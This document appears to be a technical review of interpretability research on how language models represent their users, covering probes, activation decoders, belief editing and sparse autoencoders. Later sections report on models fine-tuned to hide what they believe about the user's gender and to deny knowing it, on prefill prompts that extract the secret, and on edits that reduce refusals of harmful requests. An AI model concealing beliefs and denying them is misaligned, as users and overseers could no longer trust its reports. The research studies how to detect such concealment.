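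Results for truth probes are similarly split. On statements that compare two numbers, an n-gram classifier identifies the true ones with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a probe's high score on them is weak evidence that the model represents truth. But wording cues learned from one kind of statement often don't help with another. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the n-gram classifier scored 0.50 (chance) on negated Spanish–English translations, while the published probes scored 0.96 and 0.99. No study has yet reported a comparable gap for user attributes.

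A probe can also fail the comparison because the researcher chose the wrong categories. Garg used linear probes to test whether a network trained on the board game Othello represented each square as black, white or empty. The probes scored 0.74, below the floor of 0.80 obtained from a record of who had placed each disc. With the squares labelled "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, linear probes scored 0.99 and recovered 92% of the headroom. A language model might likewise represent its users in categories other than age bands and three levels of education.

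Wording baselines for other properties vary just as widely. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorted questions into six levels of mental difficulty, and its probes reached 90% accuracy against 73% for a text classifier. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which studied answers that flatter the user, a text classifier came within 0.01 to 0.08 of the probes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the same scale, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that word patterns alone reach 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Word patterns do less well on sentiment, where a phrase like "not bad" is praise. The text classifier for toxicity improved with more labelled examples, from 0.84 with 500 to 0.90 with about 5,000. A probe that beats the text classifier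 only when labels are scarce might still show that the network had already organised the information.

### Does rising accuracy with depth rule out surface reading?

Chen and colleagues took the rise in their probes' accuracy from early to late layers as evidence against surface reading. A basic theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, undercuts this. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied it to probes. If $T$ is the property, $S$ the text and $R$ the activations that the network computes from the text, then

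$$I(T; R) \le I(T; S)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Computation can lose information about the user but cannot create any. Each layer works from the output of the previous one, so a late layer as a whole cannot contain more information about the user than an early one. Higher accuracy can only mean that the information has become easier to extract at the token where the probe looks.

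The reading probes' accuracy is bound to rise somewhat across layers because of the token they read. It is the last token of the appended phrase, which is the same in every conversation. Before the first layer, that token's vector is identical for male and female users, so a probe can do no better than chance. Attention then brings in information from the conversation. A probe for something irrelevant, such as whether the user mentioned a Tuesday, would also start at chance and could only improve in later layers.

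Hewitt and Liang give a further reason not to compare layers by accuracy alone. In ELMo, an earlier language model, linear probes for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. But the gap in accuracy between real and random tags was wider on the second layer, at 31.4 points against 26.0 on the first. The first layer may have scored slightly higher only because individual words are easier to identify there.

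A stronger version of the depth argument would compare probe accuracy on gender with probe accuracy on irrelevant facts about the wording, both measured at the same token. If accuracy on gender kept rising in later layers after accuracy on those facts had levelled off, those layers would be doing more than gathering information about the wording.

### What the floor leaves standing

A high floor limits what a probe score can prove, but it doesn't show that Llama-2-Chat lacks a user model. The success of an n-gram classifier also can't explain the steering results, because Chen and colleagues changed the model's answers without changing the text. The control probes scored below the floor on all four attributes, yet they steered better than the reading probes. This fits the work of Elazar and colleagues, who found no correlation between how accurately a probe read a property and how much BERT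 relied on it.

Steering has the opposite weakness, because it shows that a direction affects the answers but not what the direction represents. The "working son" in *Reading Between the Prompts* suggests that such directions can encode the vocabulary of the training data as well as an identity.

### Probes on real conversations

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, trained probes on conversations by real people who had reported their demographics. One dataset, PRISM, has 8,011 conversations by 1,500 participants from 75 countries. The other, the Community Alignment Dataset, supplied 26,521 English conversations by 1,220 people in India and the United States. The team kept each participant's conversations together when splitting the data, so that a probe could not score well by recognising a participant's style.

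The probes did far worse than probes trained on role-play. The scores are macro F1, which penalizes both missed members of a group and false alarms and weights every group equally. The best scores on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B were around 0.4 with all groups included and around 0.7 with two groups of equal size, where guessing gives about 0.5. The probes beat random guessing and always choosing the largest group, but only in some of the later layers.

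Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that models struggle to infer demographics from realistic conversations, but the low scores alone do not establish this, because real users may reveal less. Garg separates these two explanations in small transformers that combine the results of simulated studies, a task where the floor and ceiling are known exactly. On noisier data, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of the headroom recovered rose from 78% to 82%. The lower score therefore reflected less informative data rather than a worse representation. Role-played conversations leave little headroom because the floor is almost at the ceiling, while ordinary conversations may leave little because the ceiling is low. Neplenbroek and colleagues report neither a wording floor nor an estimate of the ceiling, so we cannot tell from their scores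 how much of the available evidence the networks used.

Their results on behaviour are stronger evidence against a large role for demographics. The team ended each conversation with questions such as what starting salary to ask for. Where average recommendations differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups was about $360, and never more than $571. Recommendations in individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000. When two users discussed the same topic, Gemma's recommendations to them differed by $1,494 on average if the users belonged to the same group and by $1,508 if they did not. When the topics differed, the figures were $1,678 and $1,681.

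Topic therefore matters more than the recorded demographics, but the models may still be responding to who the user is. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, and those about budget travel or looking for a job led to lower ones. A model that estimated its user's wealth could produce the same pattern, and neither collection records income, so the data can't rule this out.

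### A dataset that would decide the matter

Garg suggests testing for a user model on data where the wording does not cue the attribute. The conversations must still contain evidence of the attribute, or the network would have nothing to infer it from. That evidence has to come from the meaning of whole sentences rather than from individual words and phrases. For example, "I started school the year the Berlin Wall fell" suggests a user in their early forties, while "My father started school the year the Berlin Wall fell" suggests someone much younger. If older users elsewhere in the dataset mention their fathers as often as younger users do, counting words and phrases will reveal little about age.

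*Structured but Silent* (2026) took a similar approach to a different property, the capabilities a model needs to fulfill a request. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right in 60% of cases, compared with 36% to 39% for three text classifiers.

A dataset for user attributes would also need real people who report their own details, and topics that are equally common in every group. No one in the test set should appear in the training set. Human readers could guess the attributes too, which would give a rough estimate of the highest accuracy to expect. Some conversations should state a fact about the user and others should state the same fact about a friend, so that a probe that only detects the topic would fail. If probes beat a wording-only baseline on such data, and steering along their directions changed the model's answers, it would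 be hard to explain both results by wording alone.

Two easier checks can use existing data. The first is to score the gender probes only on the conversations that Llama-2-Chat wrote. The n-gram floor for gender is only 0.77 there, so a probe could score considerably higher, but the published probe scores combine conversations from both generators. The second is to train a text classifier on the same synthetic chats and test it on the Reddit comments that Chen and colleagues used to test the gender probe. Its score would give the floor for those comments.

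### Different cues for the same identity

If a network had one concept of "female user", a woman's name, a plain statement of gender and a woman's chat history should all activate it, and the network's answers should shift in similar ways. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested this on the answers of seven models in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. They conveyed age, gender or ethnicity through six cues. Four were a name or an explicit label, placed in either the system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model) or the user's message. The other two were chat histories, one by a real person and one by a language model. The questions came from four datasets of advice, medical claims, personal disputes and political writing, which the team divided into eight tasks.

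Across all questions, answers under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. Much of that agreement probably comes from the questions themselves, since some jobs pay more than others regardless of who asks. The differences between groups were much less consistent. Across the 24 combinations of eight tasks and three attributes, explicit labels in the user's message produced significant differences in 20, real chat histories in nine, and names in the system prompt in one. The differences from chat histories exactly matched those from any other cue in only two of the nine cases. On the personal disputes and the political writing, explicit labels reversed the pattern that chat histories often produced for Black and white users.

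Weeber and colleagues infer that models do not directly connect a name or a chat history to their internal representation of the explicit label. However, they measured only answers, and a model could represent the same identity each time but respond to it differently. They note that a user who says "I am a woman" before asking a question may appear to want an answer that takes her gender into account. Each identity also had only five chat histories, and the team did not control their topics, which may account for some of the differences.

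Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) found in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* that indirect cues also produce results inconsistent with one another, with dialect differing most from the rest. Holmov and colleagues saw a similar failure inside the network, where probes trained on explicit cues did poorly on natural conversations. A more direct test would be to remove a direction learned from one cue, such as explicit statements, while the model answers users identified only by name or chat history. If the answers became less tailored to those users, the cues would share at least part of a representation, even if the model normally responds to each differently.

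## Decoding and editing what the model believes about its user

Most of the probes described so far learned from labels about the user, such as a role assigned in a prompt, an identity stated in a greeting or a survey answer. When a model misjudges a user, a probe trained on such labels learns to predict the user's actual attributes instead of the mistaken belief behind the model's answers. Choi and colleagues, from the research organisation Transluce, and Holmov and colleagues take their labels from the model instead. Choi and colleagues infer the labels from what the model's ordinary answers presuppose about the user, while Holmov and colleagues ask the model multiple-choice questions. Both teams then edit the belief and check whether the model's output changes to match.

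### Collecting revealed beliefs

Choi and colleagues infer revealed beliefs from replies to follow-up requests. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the reply names the Kanda Renewal Centre in Tokyo, the model has treated the user as a resident of Japan. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, picks the value that each reply presupposes from a list, which also offers "none of the above". Because the order of the list can affect the choice, the team repeats the question with the options shuffled. For $N$ replies and $m$ orderings, the revealed belief in a value $a$ is the judge's average probability,

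$$p(a) = \frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_{\text{judge}}(a \mid y_i, o_j)$$

where $y_i$ is a reply and $o_j$ an ordering of the options.

The team generated a dataset called SynthSys to train a decoder. It covers 80 attributes, from marital status to how often someone exercises, with 3 to 20 possible values each. In every example, a system prompt either states the attribute or hints at it, as in "The user is a mother of 2 children". The user then asks a question for which the attribute matters. In one example, the system prompt describes someone who exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day.

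Models often ignore such hints. The team kept an example only if the intended value $a^*$ was the most probable one and the system prompt had raised its probability above the model's default:

$$p(a^*) > p_{\text{default}}(a^*) + 0.01$$

The default comes from asking the same question with an empty system prompt. Without this condition, an example about an American user could pass only because the model assumes that users live in the United States. In total, 78,964 of 399,232 examples passed for Llama 3.1 8B, and 109,514 of 421,632 passed for the 70B model. Some may have passed by luck, since the margin is small and the team sampled only two replies per example. Two stronger models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, therefore checked the replies again before writing questions and answers for the decoder's training.

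The filter keeps only the cases in which the model believes the system prompt's description of the user. The model is therefore never wrong about its user in SynthSys, and a decoder that predicted the facts about the user would score as well as one that predicted the model's belief. Distinguishing the two decoders requires conversations in which the model is sometimes mistaken.

### Training the decoder

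Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about a network's activations in plain language. They trained a language model to do this much as developers train models to answer questions about images, with activations in place of the image. Their training questions were about the assistant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example "In what way does the assistant craft its responses to the user?" Choi and colleagues adapted the method to questions about the user.

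Their decoder starts as a copy of the subject model (the model under study), and training adjusts only a small set of added weights. Some evidence suggests that a copy has an advantage over other models. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several models to describe what activations in Llama 3.1 8B respond to. They scored each description by how well the activations it predicted on new text correlated with the real ones, with 100 as a perfect correlation. Copies of the 8B model scored about 50, the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 34, and Qwen3-8B scored 21.

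Training on a SynthSys example has four steps:

1. The subject model reads the system prompt and the user's message.
2. The researchers record its activations $h$, but only at the tokens of the user's message.
3. They give the decoder a row of question marks, one for each recorded token, followed by a question $q$ about the user. They then overwrite the decoder's activations at the question marks with the recorded ones.
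4. They adjust the added weights to make the correct answer $r$ more probable, which means maximising the average of $\log p_{\text{decoder}}(r \mid q, h)$.

The second step matters because the message about calories doesn't mention exercise. The decoder can answer only if attention has already carried something about the user's exercise habits from the system prompt to the later tokens. This rules out the simplest shortcut, reading the system prompt itself. But attention could still be carrying forward the words of the hint rather than an estimate of the person.

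The team built two main versions of the 8B decoder. The single-layer version takes activations from layer 15, about halfway through the subject model, and inserts them at the decoder's first layer. The all-layer version copies the activations from every layer into the corresponding decoder layer. To test generalisation, the team also trained decoders without any examples about gender, age, religious affiliation, region, employment or marital status.

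### Reading beliefs from activations

Choi and colleagues measure reading by "consistency", the share of conversations in which the decoder's most probable answer matches the model's revealed belief. They compared the decoders with linear probes and with asking the subject model about the user, using both open and multiple-choice questions.

One test used SelfDescribe, a dataset of short self-descriptions written by language models. In one example, a user who can't start the day without kimchi jjigae, a Korean stew, asks for a hypothetical Wikipedia infobox about themselves, and the country the model enters counts as its revealed belief. Decoders that had never trained on gender predicted it at least as well as asking the subject model an open question did. They did worse on country, occupation and religion, each of which has more than 60 possible values. Asking multiple-choice questions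 also often worked well, except for gender, which models more often avoid discussing.

PRISM, the collection of real conversations whose participants reported their demographics, was a harder test. Choi and colleagues could measure revealed beliefs there only for gender and only in the 8B model, because every other combination they tried produced heavily biased answers. They asked the model to write an infobox and an obituary for each user and kept the conversations in which both implied the same gender, whether or not that gender was correct.

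The decoder matched participants' reported gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief more often, 73% of the time, as would be expected if it had learned to report what the model believes. It also predicted revealed beliefs better than a linear probe trained on participants' reported gender, even though the probe was trained on PRISM conversations and the decoder was not.

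Whether 73% is a good score depends on how often the model assumed each gender. If it had assumed that 70% of its users were men, a decoder that always answered "male" would have scored 70%. The comparison with the linear probe also doesn't show that a decoder is the better tool. The probe received activations from only five tokens, while the decoder received the user's whole last message. The probe was also trained on a different kind of label. The result is stronger evidence for training on revealed beliefs than for needing a language model to decode them.

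For the 70B model, the only available target was participants' reported gender. The decoder scored 0.47, an open question to the model 0.26, and a multiple-choice question 0.06. The decoder did much better than either question, but its accuracy was still low, since always giving the same gender would score about 0.5 if men and women wrote similar numbers of conversations. Direct questions probably scored low because the model avoided answering, not because it misjudged gender, since random guessing would do far better than 0.06. Direct questions about gender also worked much worse on the 70B model than on the 8B model, and Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable.

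### Decoding a belief or reconstructing the text

A decoder could answer correctly without reading any belief, for example by recovering the word "kimchi" from the activations and inferring for itself that the user is Korean. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using LatentQA decoders trained as Pan and colleagues had proposed. On questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, the decoder averaged 0.64 when given Llama's activations, the same as an ordinary copy of Llama given the original text instead.

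Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. That copy scored 0.82 on currencies, against 0.79 for the decoder, but it did worse on athletes. In a test where the decoder knew facts that the subject model did not, the decoder often answered from its own knowledge.

This objection applies especially to the user-belief decoders, because they are copies of the subject model and share its stereotypes. A decoder that reconstructed the conversation and guessed the user's gender from it would tend to make the same mistakes as the subject model. Its answers would then match the model's revealed beliefs better than the facts, which is the pattern Choi and colleagues found on PRISM. Their comparison with direct questions doesn't rule out this explanation, because the subject model may decline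 to say what it could infer. A better control would fine-tune the same copy on the same questions, but give it the conversation's text instead of the subject model's activations.

Results from the decoder that Choi and colleagues trained on Pan and colleagues' data add to this concern. Its training questions were not designed around user attributes, yet it was almost perfectly accurate on SelfDescribe and did about as well on PRISM as the decoders trained on SynthSys. A general ability to recover what a text was about would explain these results.

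In at least one experiment, a decoder reported an attribute of the user that appeared nowhere in the conversation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, studied versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to treat every user as a particular gender and to deny knowing it. The test prompts contained no information about the user's gender. A decoder trained on a broad mix of tasks, none involving activations from fine-tuned models, identified the concealed gender more accurately than the earlier interpretability methods in the comparison. However, fine-tuning had fixed the belief in advance, so the experiment doesn't test whether decoders can report a belief that a model forms about an individual user.

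Another design makes it easier to see what a decoder relies on. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) placed an encoder between Llama 3.1 8B and the decoder. At each token, the encoder passes the decoder only the 16 most active of 32,768 learned concepts. The team trained the decoder on 78 SynthSys attributes and tested it on gender and age. With enough earlier training on web text, it was about as accurate as a decoder that received the full activations.

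In one example, the system prompt mentions "male-pattern genetic predispositions" and the user asks about hormonal imbalances. The relevant active concepts normally respond to the names Jeff and Luis. Neither name occurs in the example, so the network has encoded more than the literal wording. But a concept that responds to men's names is closer to "text associated with men" than to "the person asking is a man".

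### Editing beliefs through the decoder

Reading accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information the decoder reads, so Choi and colleagues measured control. They edited the activations until the decoder's output described a different user, put the edited activations back into the subject model, and checked whether the model's output changed accordingly.

To change the model's belief about a user's country from Switzerland to Lebanon, for example, the researchers have GPT-5.1 write ten questions with answers that fit a Lebanese user. They calculate how a small change in each activation would affect the probability of those answers, shift all the activations to make the answers more likely, and repeat this 20 times. The method doesn't need a precomputed direction for "Lebanese user", because the decoder's answers guide each step.

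Edits made with the all-layer decoder worked on most of the SelfDescribe examples. The decoder's answer switched almost immediately, and the subject model's output followed more gradually. The single-layer decoder's answer switched just as readily, but the subject model's output changed little.

A single layer can be enough for reading because the residual stream at layer 15 still holds most of what earlier layers wrote into it. Editing that layer alone is less effective, perhaps because attention has by then already passed some information about the user from the message to the tokens after it, and an edit to the message doesn't change those copies. The all-layer edits overwrite the message's activations from the start, before the information spreads.

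The single-layer edits may also exploit quirks of the decoder. The procedure finds whichever change most easily alters the decoder's answer, and the subject model's later layers may not respond to that change. Results from another decoder favour this explanation. It read the keys and values at every layer, the vectors through which attention takes information from earlier tokens. If the only problem were editing too late, editing the keys and values throughout the network should have solved it. This decoder read beliefs about as well as the others, but its edits had as little effect as the single-layer ones. However, steps of the same size may have been too small for keys and values. The all-layer decoder may also have succeeded partly because it changes 32 layers of activations instead of one.

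Reading accuracy was also a poor predictor of control in other comparisons. The decoder trained on Pan and colleagues' data read SelfDescribe almost perfectly but steered worse than those trained on SynthSys. Decoders trained on the unfiltered version of SynthSys read less accurately than those trained on the filtered version, yet steered just as well. A developer who wanted to correct a model's belief about its user would have to test the edits directly.

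### Editing neurons for France, India and South Korea

An edit chosen by the decoder would be expected to change the decoder's own answer, so Choi and colleagues also used edits that they found without it. They traced which neurons, the individual units of the network's MLPs, most affected the country that Llama 3.1 8B entered in a user's infobox. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a method of this kind in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that neurons work about as well for this tracing as the features of sparse autoencoders, which researchers had usually preferred as easier to interpret.

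The team searched the results by hand and selected 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They set these neurons to between 10% and 90% of an extreme value from their usual range, only at the tokens of the user's message. As they increased the strength of the France neurons, Llama became more likely to enter "France" for users who had said they were from elsewhere. The decoder's answers tracked this shift reasonably closely, although it had not been trained on such edits. The single-layer decoder tracked it just as well as the all-layer one, so its failure to steer doesn't mean it was reading the wrong layer.

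These edits also weaken the text-reconstruction objection. The user's words stayed the same while the decoder's answer changed along with the model's behaviour, so the decoder must have been responding to something in the activations besides the original text.

These results do not show that the neurons represent the user. The team chose the neurons for their effect on a country name in an infobox, and neurons that make France more prominent as a topic would have the same effect. A decoder that detected the topic could then output "France" in response to a question about the user. Strengthening the France neurons while the user requests an infobox about a colleague would test this. If the infobox described the colleague as French, the neurons would not be specific to the user.

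### Belief self-distillation

Holmov and colleagues' method, belief self-distillation, trains two matrices rather than a language model as the decoder. Together, the matrices contain about 0.01% as many parameters as the model being studied. In distillation, one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. Here, both networks are frozen copies of the same model, and the method trains only the connection between them.

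The method begins with elicited beliefs. The model reads a conversation $c$ and answers multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes $a$. Five are demographic. The other eight describe how the user approaches the conversation, such as whether they trust AI, how they feel, or whether they want the truth or just confirmation. Averaging over differently worded and ordered questions gives a probability for each option, written $b_a(c)$. The remaining steps train the connection:

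1. One copy, the teacher, reads only the conversation. The researchers record the residual stream at its last token in a chosen layer, $h_T(c)$, which is a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. The read map $A$ compresses it into a user vector of 128 numbers, $v(c) = A\,h_T(c)$.
3. The other copy, the student, sees a question about the user but not the conversation. The write map $B$ turns the user vector back into 4,096 numbers and adds them to the student's activations: $\tilde{h}_S = h_S + B\,v(c)$.
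4. The student answers the question with probabilities $\hat{b}_a(c)$. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ to bring these closer to $b_a(c)$.

The loss for one attribute is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b_a \,\|\, \hat{b}_a) = \sum_k b_a(k)\,\log\frac{b_a(k)}{\hat{b}_a(k)}$$

where $k$ runs over the answer options. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows when the student gives low probability to an answer that the full model favours. If the model gives "university" a probability of 0.9 after reading a conversation and the student gives it 0.5, the loss pushes $A$ and $B$ to pass on more evidence of education. The student knows nothing else about the conversation, so that evidence has to pass through the 128 numbers.

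The researchers trained on about 50,000 conversations. Just under half of the full collection came from WildChat, a set of real chats. The rest were adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, which they included because ordinary chats rarely reveal a hostile user. They repeated the procedure for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

The teacher's activations come from before anyone has asked about the user. This improves on the reading probes of Chen and colleagues, which used activations from after an unfinished sentence about the user's age or gender. That sentence might itself have prompted the model's guess.

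However, the user vector might contain only a compact summary of the conversation's topic and tone, from which the student infers beliefs about the user when it reads the question. For example, the student could infer education, intent and emotional state from "polite request for help with a university assignment". Testing whether the vector also preserves facts unrelated to the user would show how selective it is.

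### Reading and writing the user vector

To check how much information the compression loses, Holmov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the model's most probable answer for each attribute. The table compares the macro F1 of probes on the user vector with that of probes on the full activations. Probes on random vectors scored 0.32. The table also gives flip rates, the share of the model's multiple-choice answers about the user that changed after an edit.

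| Model | Macro F1, user vector | Macro F1, full activations | Flips, user vector | Flips, raw steering | Flips, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The 32-fold compression lowers macro F1 by at most 0.04, so the user vector keeps nearly everything a linear probe can find. The scores are far from perfect even on the full activations. Noise in the targets may be part of the reason, because individual versions of a question agreed with the majority answer only 72% to 78% of the time on average.

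To make an edit from male to female, the researchers take the average user vector for conversations in which the model answers "female" and subtract the average for those in which it answers "male". They scale this difference to a standard length and add it to the activations through $B$. Raw steering does the same with the full activations, without $A$ or $B$. The researchers tested 86 pairs of values per model and, for each method, used the strength that worked best while no more than 15% of answers broke down. The strengths they tried for Llama ranged from 0.16 to 1.91 times the average length of the activation vector, so some edits were larger than the activations they modified.

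Editing through the user vector did better than raw steering on 82 of the 86 pairs in Llama, 66 in OLMo and 54 in Qwen, but more than half of OLMo's answers stayed the same. Edits to the user's trust in AI or tolerance of its errors flipped 86% to 100% of answers in all three models, while edits to the user's continent flipped 75% in Llama, 32% in OLMo and 18% in Qwen. Trust and tolerance each have two possible values, whereas an edit to the continent has to favour one of six.

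Flip rates exaggerate the difference between Llama and Qwen. The average shift in probability was 0.31 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen, so Llama's answers may have been closer to flipping to begin with.

To test whether any compression would work as well as the learned write map, the researchers replaced $B$ with a random matrix of the same kind and kept the user vector and the edit the same. The learned map gave the higher flip rate on 85 of 86 pairs for Llama, 62 for Qwen and 71 for OLMo. Like the user-belief decoders, the method shows that finding information about a user is easier than finding where to write it.

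The comparison favors $B$ because $B$, unlike raw steering, was trained to change answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, and the flip rate measures changes in those same answers. Raw steering's 21% on Llama therefore shows only that a difference of averages is not a good way to find a direction for the attribute, and the model's activations may still contain a usable one.

### Probes trained on explicit cues

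If models represent every user the same way, a probe trained on people who describe themselves should also work on people who don't. Holmov and colleagues tested this by imitating the probes from *Reading Between the Prompts*. They placed a statement about the user, such as "I don't have much money", before an unrelated task, such as explaining why people must file tax returns. They trained one set of probes on these prompts and another on the model's elicited beliefs about users in the chats and adversarial prompts, which they together call natural conversations. They then tested each set on both kinds of text.

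| Model | Explicit-cue probes, on explicit cues | Explicit-cue probes, on natural conversations | Belief probes, on explicit cues | Belief probes, on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The scores are again macro F1, with chance at about 0.34, so the explicit-cue probes lose almost all of their advantage over guessing when users don't introduce themselves. A little information does transfer, since the probes still scored about 0.66, against 0.5 for chance, on a measure of how well they rank the right answer above the wrong ones.

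The near-perfect scores on explicit cues are weak evidence that the model has a concept of the user. Each attribute value had only four phrasings, and the test set used new tasks but the same phrasings. A probe could therefore score 0.99 by recognising wording from training, such as "I don't have much money", and it would then fail on text without those phrasings.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that stated and naturally inferred attributes can produce different representations, but their table suggests a weaker conclusion. The belief probes scored 0.58 to 0.72 on explicit statements without being trained on them, so stated and inferred attributes must share some of their representation. The explicit-cue probes may have missed the shared part because the phrases were easier to detect. These probes' scores on natural conversations are also lower because the labels change from stated facts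 to the model's beliefs. More than half of the collection those conversations come from consists of adversarial prompts, which differ from the training prompts in many ways besides how users reveal themselves.

Researchers still can't assume that a probe that works on users who introduce themselves will also work on ordinary users. Yan and colleagues avoided this problem in their film study by deriving their directions from hints instead of stated identities. Training on stated attributes does not always prevent transfer, though. SynthSys system prompts often state the attribute outright, yet the decoders trained on them worked to some extent on PRISM. The training set had tens of thousands of system prompts covering dozens of attributes, so memorising a few phrases would not have helped the decoders much.

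### Multiple-choice answers and ordinary advice

Revealed beliefs are more useful than elicited ones for learning what affects the answers a user gets. A multiple-choice question makes a model choose even when it would otherwise have formed no view. When questioned, Llama classed 94% of users as university-educated. It may assume this in all its replies or guess it only when asked, and the elicited answer doesn't show which. However, elicited beliefs can be measured for every conversation and attribute, while Choi and colleagues could measure revealed beliefs on real conversations for only one user attribute in one model.

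An edit that flips the answer to "What is this user's income level?" changes the model's report about the user, but it may not change the model's travel advice. Holmov and colleagues give a few examples of edits that changed other responses, including a story's protagonist and a film recommendation, but they didn't count how often this happened. Outside multiple choice, they systematically measured only the effect on refusals of harmful requests, which became less frequent when they edited the user's perceived intent.

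Choi and colleagues come closer to testing ordinary behaviour, but their steering tests still use infoboxes, which have a line for each attribute. For gender, they measured the probability of the next word after "gender =", and they used the same kind of measure when they edited neurons for country. For the other attributes, they let the model write the infobox freely and had a judge assess the result. SynthSys includes more natural requests, such as what to wear to a friend's wedding, but the team used these to test reading the model's beliefs about its user, not editing them. The strongest evidence that an edit changes advice is therefore still Chen and colleagues' earlier steering experiment, which tested answers to ordinary requests.

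*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for attributing a belief to a model. A single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, should contain all the relevant information that the model uses, so that its responses to different instructions follow from $z$. For a user's country, one edit should change the exchange rate, the licensing office and the emergency number together, by amounts that the same $z$ predicts. If the edit changed only the infobox, it would have altered one kind of answer rather than a belief. Researchers could run this test with the trained maps that Holmov and colleagues have released and the requests that Choi and colleagues have released, using a judge to score the replies.

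## Sparse features and verbal descriptions of activations

Choi et al. and Holmov et al. each started from a list of user attributes. If a model sorts its users in a way that neither list includes, their methods will miss it, just as Garg's probes for black and white discs missed how the Othello network represented the board. Sparse autoencoders don't need such a list, and neither do natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English. Researchers train both without labels, then check whether any of the resulting features or descriptions are about the user.

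### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation $x$ as a sum $\hat{x}$ of dictionary features, weighted by coefficients $a_i$. The dictionary can have more entries than the activation has numbers, so something has to stop the network from simply copying its input. *Position* (2025), a paper that recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknowns, describes a training loss with two terms:

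$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises every active feature, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training therefore favours features that each account for a large part of many activations. Whether the user's age gets its own feature depends on how often and how strongly age affects the model's activations on the training text. If that text comes mainly from the web, it includes writing by many authors but few conversations with chatbots.

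Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this loss doesn't require features to be understandable to people. Researchers add the labels afterwards and test each one by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. But the test can't distinguish a label that describes what the feature does from one that describes something correlated with it. For example, the label "female user" might pass for a feature that tracks women's clothing if mostly women mention dresses in the test conversations, then fail when a man is shopping for his daughter.

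### Recovering a concealed gender

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested whether sparse features could reveal what a model was hiding about its user. They built the gender-concealing versions of Gemma 2 9B on which Karvonen and colleagues later tested their decoder. They trained each version on 500 first-person questions about topics such as health and lifestyle, with answers that suited a woman in one version and a man in the other. They used further examples to train both versions to deny knowing the user's gender. They also mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, because training on a few narrow examples can leave an unrealistically obvious trace in the activations.

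The fine-tuned models used the hidden fact. On new two-option questions whose correct answer depended on the user's gender, they scored about as well as the original Gemma did when the prompt stated the gender. But when a user asked "Just between us, what's my gender?", the female version replied that it had no information.

Cywiński and colleagues applied an existing sparse autoencoder to a middle layer and ranked the features by

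$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is the feature's average activation over selected tokens and $d_f$ is the share of general text on which it is active. The second factor pushes down features that are active almost everywhere. A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, then read descriptions of the top features and guessed the user's gender.

When users asked about their gender directly, the feature descriptions made these guesses more accurate than the conversation alone did. However, lists of individual words derived from the activations were generally more useful than feature descriptions, which tend to be broader. The most successful methods didn't need the activations. The guesses were right more than 90% of the time when the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, with words such as "My secret is:", or had the model continue the user's side of the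 conversation.

The main comparison did not include a linear probe, so it does not show whether the dictionary finds anything that a probe would miss. The experiment also has the same weakness as Karvonen and colleagues' test, because fine-tuning had fixed the user's gender in advance.

Features that describe the text, rather than the user, can also be useful. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to select sparse features that help determine whether a user is male or female. The prompt covers features related to pronouns, names, titles and explicit references to gender, and excludes weaker associations. These features can help an investigator guess the user's gender even if the dictionary contains no feature that means "the person asking is a woman".

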